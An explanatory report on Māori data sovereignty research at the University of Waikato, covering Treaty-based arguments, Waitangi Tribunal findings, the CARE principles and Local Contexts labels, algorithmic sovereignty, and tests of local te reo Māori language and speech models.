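# Māori data sovereignty research at the University of Waikato and its bearing on AI

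## Māori data, the Treaty of Waitangi and the Waikato researchers

Māori data sovereignty is the claim that Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand (Aotearoa in Māori), should govern data from or about them. It is part of a wider Indigenous movement, whose representatives have complained at United Nations workshops since the 2000s that official statistics fit their worldviews badly and that they have little say in how those statistics are governed. Scholars at the University of Waikato in Hamilton did much to develop the New Zealand version and have since applied it to artificial intelligence.

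The national Māori Data Sovereignty Network, Te Mana Raraunga, has close ties to the University of Waikato but is not part of it. According to the network, the idea for it came from a workshop in Australia in July 2015, where Māori researchers and practitioners discussed what Indigenous rights might mean for data. Participants at a meeting in Hopuhopu that October agreed to form the network, and its charter was approved at another meeting in Auckland in April 2016.

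The founders had a local reason to hurry, because New Zealand's government was building the Integrated Data Infrastructure, a research database that links anonymised records about individuals across tax, health, education, justice, benefits and other systems. The founders wrote in an appendix to Te Mana Raraunga's *Māori Data Sovereignty Network Charter* that they could not yet see how the database would benefit Māori, or how Māori would come to govern their part of it.

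### Three terms and three rules

The working definitions come from Te Mana Raraunga's brief *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018). Māori data is digital or digitisable information or knowledge that comes from Māori people or concerns them, their language, culture, resources or environments. Māori data sovereignty means the "inherent rights and interests" of Māori in collecting, owning and using that data. Māori data governance means the principles, structures, legal instruments and policies that give Māori control over their data, and the ways of holding people to account.

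The first definition is very wide. It covers a recording of an elder telling a tribal history, a Māori taxpayer's file, a survey of fish in a tribe's river, and a paper archive that nobody has scanned. The charter adds data from Māori organisations and businesses, and data that researchers use to compare Māori with other groups. This breadth matters for the legal argument because the case for Māori authority is easier to make for some kinds of data than for others.

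"Data sovereignty" had a meaning before Indigenous scholars took it up. The network distinguishes three rules for deciding whose law or governance applies:

- In the ordinary sense, data falls under the laws of the nation that stores it.
- Indigenous data sovereignty looks to the nation from which someone collected the data.
- Māori data sovereignty holds that Māori data should come under Māori governance.

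If a Māori health provider stores its patients' records with an American cloud company whose servers are in Australia, the laws of New Zealand, the United States and Australia all apply, not just those of the country where the servers are, according to *Mana Raraunga*, published by New Zealand's national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi. The American Cloud Act of 2018 gives the United States government access to data that a US-owned company stores anywhere in the world, so moving the servers to Auckland would not prevent American access to the records.

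The second rule depends on what counts as a nation. If it means New Zealand, the records return to New Zealand law. Indigenous scholars use the term more broadly. *Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (Brown, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) includes Indigenous nations among those whose laws should govern data about their people. The third rule applies this idea directly to Māori, and under it the location of the servers does not by itself determine which laws should govern the data.

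It also does not settle which Māori body should decide. Authority might lie with an iwi (tribe), a hapū (a kin group within a tribe), a whānau (extended family) or a national body, and these may disagree. The network promised in its charter to support protocols for iwi authority over data. It also offered its members' expertise where no mandated Māori body exists.

### The six principles

The 2018 brief turns the claim into six principles, each with a Māori name, and groups sixteen numbered statements under them. The table gives one demand for each principle.

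| Principle | English gloss | One demand |
|---|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga | Authority | Store Māori data in New Zealand "whenever possible" |
| Whakapapa | Relationships | Record where data came from, why and in what context someone collected it, and who was involved |
| Whanaungatanga | Obligations | Balance the rights of individuals, including privacy, with those of the groups they belong to |
| Kotahitanga | Collective benefit | Develop a Māori workforce able to collect, manage and govern data |
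| Manaakitanga | Reciprocity | Base collection and use on free, prior and informed consent |
| Kaitiakitanga | Guardianship | Let Māori decide which Māori data are open (noa) and which restricted (tapu) |

Some of these demands require little more than good record-keeping. Any database manager could meet the whakapapa (genealogy) demand, which is that users should be able to trace where data came from. The demand for local storage is harder to meet, because the government has a "Cloud First" policy that favours cloud services, and some of its data sits offshore or with foreign-owned companies. Local storage is required only "whenever possible", which allows for this but would also allow an agency to decide that it is never possible.

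Whanaungatanga departs furthest from existing law. New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 protects personal information but, as Royal Society Te Apārangi points out, makes no provision for the rights of groups. The network holds that collective Māori rights will in some contexts prevail over those of individuals. One possible reason is that a person who publishes their own genome also discloses something about every close relative. The brief does not specify which contexts those are, or who rules on a dispute between a member and the group, and a sceptic could fairly ask for an answer before agreeing to the principle.

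The consent requirement has a similar exception: where consent is less well defined, stronger governance must make up for it. This concession is realistic because nobody can go back to every person in a large linked database each time a researcher has a new question. It also makes the use of data depend less on individual agreement and more on whichever body governs the data.

### The argument from Te Tiriti

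Te Tiriti o Waitangi is the Māori text of the treaty that Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. Brown and colleagues summarise its three articles. Article 1 gives the Crown kāwanatanga (loosely, governance). Article 2 recognises the chiefs' existing authority and continues their control over their taonga, or treasured things. Article 3 gives Māori equal rights as citizens.

From there the argument for Māori authority over data takes three steps:

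1. Article 2 protects Māori authority over taonga.
2. Data can be taonga. Brown and colleagues draw here on earlier work by Dewes and by Hudson and others, who argued in 2017 that Māori data records observations of the world and is a source of information about Māori people, language and environments.
3. The Crown has a duty to protect taonga, and must therefore protect Māori rights to control their data.

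Few people would dispute that Article 2 protects taonga of some kind. The claim that data can be taonga is more contentious, because data does not become precious merely by describing something precious. A photograph of a meeting house, for example, is not a meeting house. Supporters can answer that much Māori knowledge was passed on by speech and has only ever existed as information, so there is no separate object behind the record. This answer is more convincing for a recorded genealogy than for a tax file.

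In its 2018 brief, the network derives Māori rights in data from the inherent rights of Indigenous peoples and from Māori relationships with land, water and the natural world. It treats Te Tiriti and the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples as recognising those rights. On this view, a narrow reading of Article 2 would weaken one basis for the claim to these rights but would not defeat the claim.

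The Declaration has less legal force than the charter suggests. In the charter, the network described New Zealand as a "signatory", but the Declaration is a UN General Assembly resolution, and states do not sign resolutions as they do treaties. New Zealand voted against it in 2007 and endorsed it in 2010. The Declaration gives the network an international standard to appeal to and a source for the demand for free, prior and informed consent.

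### What the Waitangi Tribunal found about data

Brown and colleagues cite the Waitangi Tribunal, the standing commission that inquires into claims that the Crown has breached the principles of the Treaty, in support of the second step. They write that its reports on two claims, Wai 262 and Wai 2522, "formally recognised that all data have the potential to be taonga", but the Tribunal's own summary of its findings on data sovereignty is narrower.

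Wai 262 concerned laws and policies affecting Māori culture and identity. The Waitangi Tribunal's report, *Ko Aotearoa Tēnei* (July 2011), addressed the work of more than 20 government departments and agencies. Its subjects included native plants and animals, conservation, arts, heritage and te reo Māori, the Māori language. The part closest to data concerns mātauranga Māori, or Māori knowledge, held by the state. According to BioHeritage's *When the Crown controls mātauranga* (2022), the Tribunal observed that nearly every Crown agency deals with mātauranga to some extent, and called for a partnership over its oversight, ownership and custody. Agencies keep a good deal of that knowledge in archives and databases, so the principle extends to some data because of the knowledge it contains.

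The Wai 2522 inquiry explicitly addressed data sovereignty. The claimants objected to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, and to its successor, the CPTPP. The agreement's electronic commerce chapter restricts, with exceptions, a government's power to require companies to keep their computing facilities in the country, which bears directly on the demand for local storage. Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 report, but the Tribunal dealt with data sovereignty in the last stage of the inquiry, after hearings in November 2020.

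The Waitangi Tribunal (2021) concluded that the chapter posed significant risks to Māori interests, and that the Crown could not meet its duty of active protection by relying on the agreement's exceptions. It found that the Crown had breached the Treaty principles of partnership and active protection in how it settled its negotiating position. The Crown had aimed to stay consistent with existing domestic policy and earlier agreements, which the Tribunal thought too passive when the governance of the digital domain affects "the integrity of the taonga that is mātauranga Māori". MFAT, the foreign ministry, also identifies mātauranga Māori as the taonga at issue in its *Submission on Wai2522 E-Commerce Report*.

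The taonga in the Tribunal's finding is Māori knowledge, which clearly includes a corpus of tribal histories. Hudson, Brown and others argue that it also includes a Māori patient's blood test, but the Tribunal's summary contains no finding that all data might be taonga. The paraphrase therefore overstates the finding. The finding is still substantial, because the Tribunal held that mātauranga Māori is at the heart of Māori identity and that the Crown could not readily balance it against trade objectives or the interests of other citizens.

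The Tribunal also stopped short of endorsing the right of control that Te Mana Raraunga claims. It found that the Crown should not settle the protection of mātauranga alone and that Māori could not do so either, and it wanted good-faith dialogue between the two.

None of this binds the government. The *Treaty of Waitangi Act 1975* established the Tribunal to "make recommendations" on claims. Parliament later let it make binding orders over licensed Crown forest land, as the Supreme Court explained in *Haronga v Waitangi Tribunal and others*, but that power does not extend to data. In the CPTPP case the Tribunal made no recommendations, although the claimants had asked it to recommend a halt to further e-commerce negotiations. Its main reason was that the Crown's position had shifted over five years and new Māori advisory bodies on trade were already at work.

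Governments can and do reject the Tribunal's advice. In August 2026, ministers rejected its call to halt a review of references to the Treaty in legislation (Te Ao Māori News, *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty clause review*, 2026). David Seymour, leader of the ACT party, said the Tribunal seemed to regard itself as "some sort of alternative government". Such references are one of the few ways that ordinary law applies the Treaty to data. For instance, the Data and Statistics Act 2022 acknowledges the Crown's responsibility to give effect to Te Tiriti and requires the government's chief statistician to engage with Māori communities. The 1975 statute it replaced did not mention the Treaty.

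### The people and institutions

Three Waikato professors appear throughout this work. Maui Hudson studies Indigenous ethics and how mātauranga and science meet. According to the University of Waikato's *Maui Hudson* page, he is director of Te Kotahi Research Institute, the university's Māori research institute. The institute has an advisory body representing all the iwi in the university's region. Hudson also co-wrote the CARE principles, which are international principles for governing Indigenous data, and helped to develop labels that attach information about Indigenous origins to research data.

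Tahu Kukutai is a demographer at Te Ngira, Waikato's institute for population research. She also co-directs Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga, a national Māori research centre. Her profile there, *Professor Tahu Kukutai FRSNZ*, lists the 2016 book *Indigenous Data Sovereignty: Toward an Agenda* among those she co-edited. Kukutai and Hudson are both founding members of Te Mana Raraunga. Because the network and the Waikato research involve some of the same people, agreement between them is not independent confirmation of the network's principles.

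Te Taka Keegan worked as a hardware engineer before returning to Waikato, where he is now professor of software engineering. According to the University of Waikato's *Te Taka Keegan* page, he has worked on Māori versions of Microsoft Windows and Office, a tool that adds long-vowel marks to Māori text, and the addition of Māori to Google Translate. He is also Co-Director Māori of the university's AI Institute, which specialises in machine learning and the real-time analysis of large data sets. Waikato researchers built WEKA, a widely used open-source machine learning package.

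The three led Tikanga in Technology, the programme that paid for much of the research on AI. Tikanga are Māori customary values, rules and practices. The University of Waikato's *New research seeks to transform data ecosystems to benefit indigenous peoples* (2020) announced NZ$6 million over four years from the Endeavour Fund of the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, starting in October 2020. The aim was to test Māori approaches to collective privacy, benefit and governance, and to produce tools that software developers could use. Hudson said linked data held "vast potential for improved wellbeing" but also major risks of group exploitation.

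The University of Waikato divides the programme into three themes: governance; the classification, provenance and valuation of data; and AI, including language processing. Some of the work took place at other universities. The James Henare Māori Research Centre at the University of Auckland was a partner in the governance theme, and the *Tikanga in Technology Report* (2025) draws on a doctorate that the programme funded at Massey University. The University of Waikato now lists the programme among Te Kotahi's past projects.

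AI makes control over data more important because it puts data to uses that the people who supplied it may never see. A model can learn from Māori text or speech, reproduce what it has learned for anyone who asks, and help an agency make decisions about Māori people. In Te Ao Māori News' *Whose history?* (2023), Keegan asked first where such systems get their information, and then how to keep it from being misappropriated. By February 2026, in Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026), he was arguing for "keeping the technology within your own environment", which extends the claim from the data to the systems that learn from it.

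## From principles for data to principles for algorithms

Te Mana Raraunga published its six principles in October 2018. On 8 November, Maui Hudson and Stephanie Russo Carroll, a public health scholar at the University of Arizona, led a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, to draft principles for Indigenous peoples everywhere. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* lists thirteen participants from institutions in eight countries. They named the principles CARE, for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

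Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020) explained in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* how the group arrived at these four principles. The organisers had compared nine existing documents, six of them Indigenous, including the Māori principles from the month before. Participants thought the three mainstream documents already dealt adequately with data itself, and they concentrated on the people behind the data and the purposes it serves, which the Indigenous documents emphasised.

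### CARE and FAIR

One of the mainstream documents was FAIR, a set of principles from 2016 under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset should have a permanent identifier, a standard way to retrieve it, a format that other software can read and a clear licence. FAIR does not require data to be open, so an archive can put its files behind a login and still comply if it explains how to get access. But FAIR does not specify who should set the conditions of access, or whether the people the data describes should benefit. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance objects that such principles ignore "power differentials and historical contexts".

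Suppose an archive holds 400 hours of interviews in te reo Māori that a linguist recorded with the elders of one hapū in the 1970s, and a company wants to use them to train a speech recognition model. The elders' descendants probably do not own the recordings. *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) points out that copyright in such material usually went to whoever made the recording.

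The archive could satisfy FAIR with a good catalogue entry, standard audio files and a licence that allows commercial reuse. The company could then train its model without ever speaking to the hapū. CARE would add these conditions:

| Principle | Aims | Possible condition for the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Inclusive development and innovation; better governance and citizen engagement; equitable outcomes | The hapū gets something useful, such as transcripts of its own recordings |
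| Authority to control | Recognised rights and interests; data that supports Indigenous governance; Indigenous governance of data | The hapū decides who may train on the recordings, even though the archive holds them |
| Responsibility | Respectful relationships; stronger community skills; data grounded in Indigenous languages and cultures | The company trains local speakers to correct transcripts and maintain the tool |
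| Ethics | Less harm and more benefit; justice; provision for future use | The hapū assesses the risks, including those of later uses |

Authority to control is the principle most likely to stop the project. A company could provide free software, hire local speakers and commission a risk assessment, and still train the model against the hapū's wishes. Carroll and colleagues rule this out by requiring data governance to meet all four principles.

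Consent is harder to settle than it appears in the table, because the same files can serve very different purposes. An elder who agreed in 1974 to help with a dictionary did not agree to speech recognition. If the hapū now approves a speech recogniser to search its own archive, that approval does not cover a speech synthesiser, which could make a dead elder appear to say things they never said. It also does not cover a language model trained on the transcripts, which might repeat a family's genealogy to anyone who asks.

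In 2023, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance extended its position with a list of twelve Indigenous rights in data, which West (2025) reproduces in *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand*. They include rights to refuse particular uses, to track reuse, and to share in the benefits from "derivatives of data". In the archive example, a derivative could be a transcription service that the company sells, so a single payment for access to the recordings might not satisfy that last right.

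### Labels and provenance

A later user can respect the hapū's conditions only if they know about them. Local Contexts, a nonprofit that Hudson advises, offers two kinds of marker. Communities use Labels to state their conditions in their own words. Institutions and researchers use Notices, which have fixed wording and signal that Indigenous rights may apply. The archive could add a disclosure Notice straight away, without the hapū's approval, and the hapū could add its Labels later.

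Several existing Local Contexts Labels would suit parts of the collection. The template for *TK Community Use Only* (TK stands for Traditional Knowledge) describes material that "is not, and never was, free, public, or available for everyone". *TK Family* is for material shared only among relatives, on terms that each community defines. With *TK Commercial*, a community says it is open to commercial use and asks to be a primary party to any negotiations. None of the three templates mentions machine learning, but the hapū could adapt the text to allow speech recognition and rule out voice synthesis.

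According to Local Contexts, each customised Label has a permanent identifier that software can read. An archive can display the Label through a live connection, which picks up any changes the community makes, or download a fixed copy. DataCite's *Local Contexts Notices and Labels* explains how both work for research datasets, to which DataCite assigns permanent identifiers.

Labels are not legally binding by themselves. Local Contexts calls them "extra-legal", meaning that they work outside existing legislation. A Creative Commons licence has legal force because a copyright holder grants it, but Creative Commons' *Sharing Indigenous Cultural Heritage Online* (2020) acknowledges that the licences do not fully cover conditions based on Indigenous rights. The company would therefore have to obey a licence from the linguist's heirs but could ignore a Label from the hapū. The archive could narrow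 this gap by writing the Label's conditions into its access agreement, which would bind the company that signs it but not someone who finds a copy of the recordings elsewhere.

Training makes the problem worse because a Label is stored in a catalogue record or beside a file, while a trained model consists of numerical parameters that don't list the recordings used to produce them. If the hapū later withdraws its permission, a live connection will update the archive's page but not the model. The developer could retrain without the recordings, which is expensive for a large model, or try to remove their influence, which is difficult to verify. Labels are therefore most useful before training, since afterwards the hapū depends on the developer having kept good records.

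A new international standard covers that kind of record-keeping. IEEE (2025), an engineering association that publishes technical standards, approved its recommended practice on the provenance of Indigenous Peoples' data on 10 September 2025 and published it on 14 November. Carroll chaired the working group, and Hudson spoke at a webinar on the standard, according to Native Nations Institute's *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard* (2026). IEEE says the standard, which remains active, covers what provenance to record, how to embed it digitally, and when and where to disclose it. In IEEE's terms, a recommended practice sets out what people should do, not what they must do.

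The standard covers AI because it defines "data actors" to include applications and systems as well as people. Carroll says in Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process...* (2025) that some data actors are now algorithms but "ultimately people are responsible". She also describes provenance as only a first step. If the company followed the standard, the hapū could find out that its recordings had gone into a model, but the standard would not give it the power to withdraw them.

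### Māori algorithmic sovereignty

Brown and colleagues apply the claim to algorithms, which they treat as a particular use of data. They argue that if Māori data should be subject to Māori laws and governance, so should algorithms that use it. They call this Māori algorithmic sovereignty and extend it to any algorithm used on Māori people or groups, or on environments in which Māori have rights and interests.

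The argument supports Māori authority over how a New Zealand agency uses a model, even if the model was built in California and contains no Māori data. When the agency uses the model to assess a Māori applicant, the applicant's details, which are Māori data, become its input. The argument gives much less support for Māori authority over how the Californian company built the model.

Brown and colleagues also use "algorithm" to mean more than computer code. They define an algorithmic system as an "iterative decision-making process that is driven by humans, data, and computational algorithms". This includes the motives for building it, who paid for it, how the designers chose the inputs, how staff interpret the outputs, what they decide, and who maintains the system. The broad definition is useful because a perfectly accurate model can still do harm if an agency built it for a bad purpose or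 misreads its results.

Their main concern is colonising bias, which they define as prejudice or injustice against an Indigenous group that stems from colonisation and leads to worse outcomes for that group. A statistical test can show that a system makes more mistakes about Māori, but someone still has to establish whether those mistakes stem from colonisation.

They keep the six headings of the Māori data principles and rewrite the statements underneath. Much of the rewriting simply extends the wording from data to algorithms and their outputs, but some changes are more substantial:

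- Context becomes transparency about who is involved, their motives and the data's origins, before anyone applies the algorithm.
- Data disaggregation becomes a duty to make clear how the system uses Māori data.
- Future use becomes sustainability, including environmental sustainability.
- Connecting with other Indigenous peoples becomes solidarity, which also includes other groups that face discrimination from algorithms.
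- New statements cover redress, so that Māori can challenge a result, and both individual and collective privacy.

The consent requirement is the most demanding. A Māori community must give free, prior and informed consent to both the development and the use of any algorithm applied to it. An iwi health clinic could probably meet this requirement for a tool that serves its own patients. A tax department that uses an algorithm to check every return for errors would need the agreement of Māori communities across the country, and Brown and colleagues do not explain how it could get that.

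### Assessing a biased algorithm

Brown and colleagues also propose a way to investigate an algorithm that already produces worse outcomes for Māori. An assessor first measures the bias, and then takes three steps:

1. Identify the components of the system and whether they contain colonising bias.
2. Use the six principles to write questions about each component, and use the answers to find fixes.
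3. Compare the bias in the repaired system with the bias in the old one.

The sample questions cover four components: process, motives, inputs and outputs. Under motives, an assessor might ask which individuals and institutions defined the algorithm's purpose and what they owe to Māori. Under inputs, the assessor might ask what control Māori have over which data is open or restricted, and under outputs, whether results about Māori get the same protection as Māori data.

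The paper does not apply the method to a real algorithm, so the example here is invented. A benefits agency has a fraud detection tool that wrongly flags 8% of Māori claimants and 4% of everyone else. Asking about motives might reveal that the agency built the tool to find overpayments and never looked for people it had underpaid. Asking about inputs might reveal that the tool was trained on past investigations, which had concentrated on Māori neighbourhoods. After the agency changes the training data, the tool wrongly flags 5% of Māori claimants and 4% of everyone else.

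This is a real improvement, which the questions helped to find and an error rate alone would not have revealed. But the method has no threshold for deciding whether the remaining gap is acceptable. It also depends on the agency knowing which claimants are Māori, so the agency may have to collect more Māori data to check for bias. Brown and colleagues leave measuring bias to other work.

Brown and colleagues chose to have assessors write new questions each time because their earlier, more fixed framework suited some algorithms but was much harder to use on others. A drawback of this flexibility is that two assessors could ask different questions about the same system and reach different conclusions. They would prefer developers to build on Māori values from the start, and regard repairs to existing systems as incremental. They also concede that the principles "may or may not increase meaningful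 Māori participation".

### What a developer would do differently

O'Neale, Wilson and colleagues give more practical advice in *Ten simple guidelines for decolonising algorithmic systems*, published in July 2025 with funding from Tikanga in Technology. Any competent team should already follow some of the guidelines, such as documenting code and stating assumptions, but others would change a developer's work more.

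One proposal is to use the project's issue tracker, where programmers normally log bugs, for complaints about the whole system. Someone could report that an assumption works badly for rural Māori families, or that an agency is misreading a score, and then see whether anyone responds. This is a concrete way to apply the principle of redress, but an affected family would need to know that the tracker exists and how to use it.

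Developers should also consider collective privacy separately from individual privacy. They often protect individuals by publishing only totals or averages, but this does little to protect a group. If a model's output shows that one small hapū has a high rate of diabetes, an insurer can treat all its members differently without knowing their names. O'Neale and colleagues warn that heavy aggregation can also make the results too generic to help the community, so developers should ask who will see the information and who will benefit.

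Under the testing guidelines, developers should document normal behaviour, then monitor inputs and outputs for changes. This is particularly useful for models whose inner workings are hard to explain. For example, a team could record the error rate for Māori users at launch and investigate if it rises after a software update.

O'Neale and colleagues support open-source methods because a public code repository records who changed what, a record they compare to whakapapa, or genealogy. But they tell developers not to expect Indigenous practitioners to donate their technology, and accept that a community may restrict access to an algorithm it helped build. They cite the Kaitiakitanga Licence of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, as a good example. Unlike a Label, a licence has legal force, but only someone with rights in the material can grant one.

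The guidelines assume that organisations will keep commissioning algorithms, and do not address whether a particular algorithm should exist. This makes them easier for developers to adopt, but it leaves out the decision that a community with real authority might most want to make.

### Openness against control

Advocates of open data can object that data is more useful when more people can check it, combine it and build on it, and that recordings of te reo Māori are already scarce. If every community can refuse to share its data, speech tools for te reo Māori may be worse than those for English. Control could also protect powerful groups within Māori society from scrutiny, for example if an iwi organisation used it to block research into its own health services.

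Members of the open data movement disagree about this. Carroll and colleagues report that in 2018 its members "hotly debated" the Open Data Charter's principle of "open by default", which some regarded as a key tenet and others as hard to define or apply. Carroll and colleagues would keep the principle but give Indigenous peoples a role in deciding what it means, and protect data that communities want to restrict. Anderson and colleagues explain that Creative Commons, whose licences exist to encourage sharing, now accepts in its joint guidance with Local Contexts that there can be legitimate reasons not to digitise heritage or share it openly.

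This reply is convincing for the elders' interviews, where the speakers never agreed to publication and the harm from disclosure is hard to undo. It is less convincing for statistics on how well a publicly funded service works, because the public has a strong interest in independent scrutiny, including when the provider is Māori. A secure research facility could allow scrutiny without releasing the data to everyone, but only if the body under scrutiny cannot veto the researchers.

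### Individuals, groups and disagreements

Collective control can also conflict with individual freedom. Suppose one elder's granddaughter wants to give his recordings to the company, and the rest of the hapū objects. A liberal critic would say the choice belongs to her family. The usual reply is that the elder was telling the hapū's history as well as his own, so her consent would expose others who had not consented. Brown and colleagues keep the data principles' call to balance individual and collective interests, but that call does not settle this case.

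The rules for Labels favour the group. According to Local Contexts, only a community account with an authorised representative can apply them, so an individual Indigenous researcher has to work through their community. The granddaughter could put a Notice on her own research but not issue a Label in the hapū's name.

That still leaves the question of who speaks for the community. Local Contexts recognises Indigenous groups' right to describe themselves, so it does not rely on governments to verify them. This protects groups that a state refuses to recognise, but it also means that an iwi and one of its hapū could make competing claims to the same recording. West stresses that no single approach to Indigenous data sovereignty works everywhere, and that it has to follow the history and governance of each place. Supporters can fairly add that governments and companies have internal disputes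 too, and that people don't treat those disputes as a reason to take away their authority over their data.

But a developer needs an answer before training begins, and the principles do not establish whether to follow the most restrictive claim or let a national body decide. Following the most restrictive claim would be cautious and would work for one hapū's archive, but for a national collection with material from dozens of iwi, it would give every claimant a veto. Letting a national body decide would be quicker, but would take authority away from the people closest to the recordings.

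### Does authority over data extend to the model?

Under Brown and colleagues' guardianship principle, Māori should be able to exercise kaitiakitanga over the inputs, outputs and computational algorithms. The case for this is that a model can reproduce its training data, and its value comes partly from that data. If Māori authority ended when training began, a company could escape every condition on the recordings by training a model on them.

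Most large models are trained on data from many sources, which makes it difficult to decide who should control them. If the 400 hours of interviews were the only training data, the hapū would have a strong claim over the resulting model. If the interviews were part of a collection of 100,000 hours in many languages, they would make up 0.4% of it. Every other community in the collection could make a similar claim, and they could not all control the same model.

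O'Neale and colleagues take a more moderate view. They say it may be appropriate for an Indigenous community that has contributed data or design to a system to keep "a degree of" guardianship and sovereignty over it. This could mean restricting access to all or part of the system, or deciding who may use it and for what. For the large multilingual model, a workable version would give the hapū a say over particular uses, such as imitating its elders' voices or selling a te reo Māori transcription service, but not control of the whole model.

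## Tests with te reo Māori language and speech models

Control over AI in te reo Māori depends partly on whether useful models can run on computers that Māori control. Te Taka Keegan tested this at Waikato with funding from Tikanga in Technology, and described the work in an undated report, *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*. He used open models, which anyone can download and run, the newest of which was released in July 2024.

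Training a large language model from scratch was far beyond the project's means. Meta used 16,000 specialised chips to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model. Keegan puts the price of one chip at US$25,000 to US$30,000, so 16,000 would cost at least US$400 million. His team worked mostly with consumer graphics cards that had 11 to 24 gigabytes of memory, and occasionally used another Waikato group's 40-gigabyte card. The hardware and the data stayed on the Hamilton campus.

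To fit models onto these cards, the team used quantisation, which stores each of a model's numbers less precisely. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes at 32 bits per number but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. In practice, a 4-bit Llama 2 of that size needed 5 to 6 gigabytes to run.

Good Māori text was also hard to find. The team gathered Wikipedia articles, government documents, theses, historic newspapers, parliamentary debates and a Māori Bible. One large public web collection contained poor Māori and a lot of text wrongly labelled as Māori. A chatbot also needs example questions with answers, and the team found no good set in Māori, so they used Google Translate on about 30% of an English set, although a native speaker had told them that such translations tended to be poor.

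### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, worked badly in these tests. One reason was the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model reads and writes. A tokenizer built for English may have no piece for a vowel with a macron, the mark for a long vowel. Google's T5 model therefore wrote *tāngata* (people) as "tngata". A multilingual version, mT5, handled macrons well, and after some training it could convert an older spelling with doubled vowels into the modern one almost perfectly.

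The chatbots did much worse. The fine-tuned Llama 2 sometimes answered in Māori and sometimes in English. When the team asked about the Treaty of Waitangi, it replied that the governments of India and Asia had arranged it in 1840. When they asked about the benefits of school, it began a sentence, then repeated "momo" until the output ended. Mistral 7B, which the team had fine-tuned on English examples, answered Māori questions in English and made up an online shop. InternLM2 translated questions instead of answering them. For example, it translated a request for information about the Kīngitanga, the Māori King movement, as "Give me a handful of kumara from the King's storehouse".

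These examples show that the models were not ready for use, but they don't show exactly why. The model, data and training method often changed together, so a bad answer could have come from the model's small size, the machine-translated examples or the training itself. Keegan suspects that extra training on theses erased much of InternLM2's ability to reason.

The report's closing summary is less reliable than its examples. It rates a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 as "moderate" in Māori, with hallucinations in 38% of outputs, but the examples come from the 7-billion-parameter version and the report gives no count to support the percentage. It also rates Mistral 7B's proficiency as "high", although the model always replied in English.

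### Retrieval from Māori documents

The team then tried retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the model unchanged. Software cuts a document into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software finds the chunks whose embeddings are most similar to the question's and gives them to the model along with the question.

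This method suits data sovereignty because the documents stay outside the model. An iwi that changes its mind can delete a document from the store without the model being retrained.

The first test used a text about navigating double-hulled canoes. The team told each model to answer only in Māori and only from the text, and to say when the text did not contain the answer. Versions of Llama 3, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma mostly replied that they did not know, repeated the question or produced nonsense. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed all three questions shown. The section on Gemma still contains an unanswered note asking Keegan "what are the answers like?"

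The search step may partly explain the poor results. The embeddings came from a model focused on more common languages, and its vocabulary does not seem to include Māori. If the software picked the wrong chunks, even a fluent model would have had no useful text to work from. Keegan recommends building embeddings for te reo Māori, which would be a much smaller job than building a language model.

A second test used a journal article, with five questions and an expected answer for each. Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model that needed about 17 gigabytes, gave what Keegan calls "reasonable answers". That seems generous, since the report prints three of them and only the one about doctors and Māori patients clearly matches the expected answer. For example, the expected answer on the purpose of a *korowai*, a type of cloak, was that it keeps a person warm and is a sign of prestige, but NeMo's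 answer mentioned flax and ancestors.

The closing summary gives NeMo's accuracy as 82% but does not show the calculation. Marking five answers right or wrong can only give a multiple of 20%. NeMo was the best of the models in this test, but the evidence does not support a more exact claim.

### Detecting machine translation

The team trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, to tell authentic Māori from the machine-translated question set, and it was correct about 98% of the time. Such a classifier could help keep bad translations out of future training data.

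The 98% figure may overstate how well the classifier would work on other text, because the two sets also differed in subject. In Keegan's examples, the authentic sentence is a ceremonial greeting, while the translated one asks for an algorithm to check an object. A classifier could do well by recognising the subject instead of signs of machine translation. The classifier also tended to label short sentences as machine-translated, regardless of who wrote them. A fairer test would compare human and machine translations of the same sentences.

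### Speech recognition and the problem it raises

OpenAI's speech-to-text model, Whisper large-v3, did so well that the team did not try to fine-tune it. It transcribed a Māori television programme of more than 24 minutes faster than real time and handled the English sentences in between. Meta's competing model, MMS, returned only a short and partly garbled transcript of a long recording.

The summary lists Whisper's accuracy as 96%, again without explaining how that figure was calculated. The sample transcripts are good but contain errors. In one sentence about the sky father and earth mother, Whisper split *kotahi* into two words, joined *tū nei* into one and left out the last three words. MMS left out the same three words, so the recording may have stopped early. Measuring the error rate properly would require a larger set of recordings with checked transcripts.

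This success complicates the argument for sovereign AI, because OpenAI built Whisper without Māori governance and it worked better off the shelf than anything the team trained. Because Whisper runs locally, an iwi could transcribe its elders' recordings without sending them overseas. The iwi would control the recordings and transcripts, but would have had no say over the speech OpenAI used to train the model.

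Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, trained its own speech recogniser on nearly 400 hours of labelled speech from a community campaign, because data sovereignty required recordings "collected with proper permissions" (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024, *Fit for our purpose, not yours*). Its later bilingual model has 120 million parameters, compared with 1.55 billion for Whisper large-v3. Te Hiku reports 92% accuracy for te reo Māori and 82% for bilingual speech, but Keegan did not test Te Hiku's recogniser and Whisper on the same recordings, so these figures do not show which is more accurate.

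Duncan and colleagues also found serious faults in FLoRes and FLEURS, two public datasets that Keegan used. The Māori sentences are translations of Wikipedia text, with wrong macrons and beginners' grammar. The translator rendered the "heavy" in "heavy traffic" as *taumaha*, which refers to physical or emotional weight. FLEURS appears to have only four Māori speakers, two of whom pronounce the language poorly. A model trained on this material can learn the mistakes, and a model that avoids them may score lower when tested on it.

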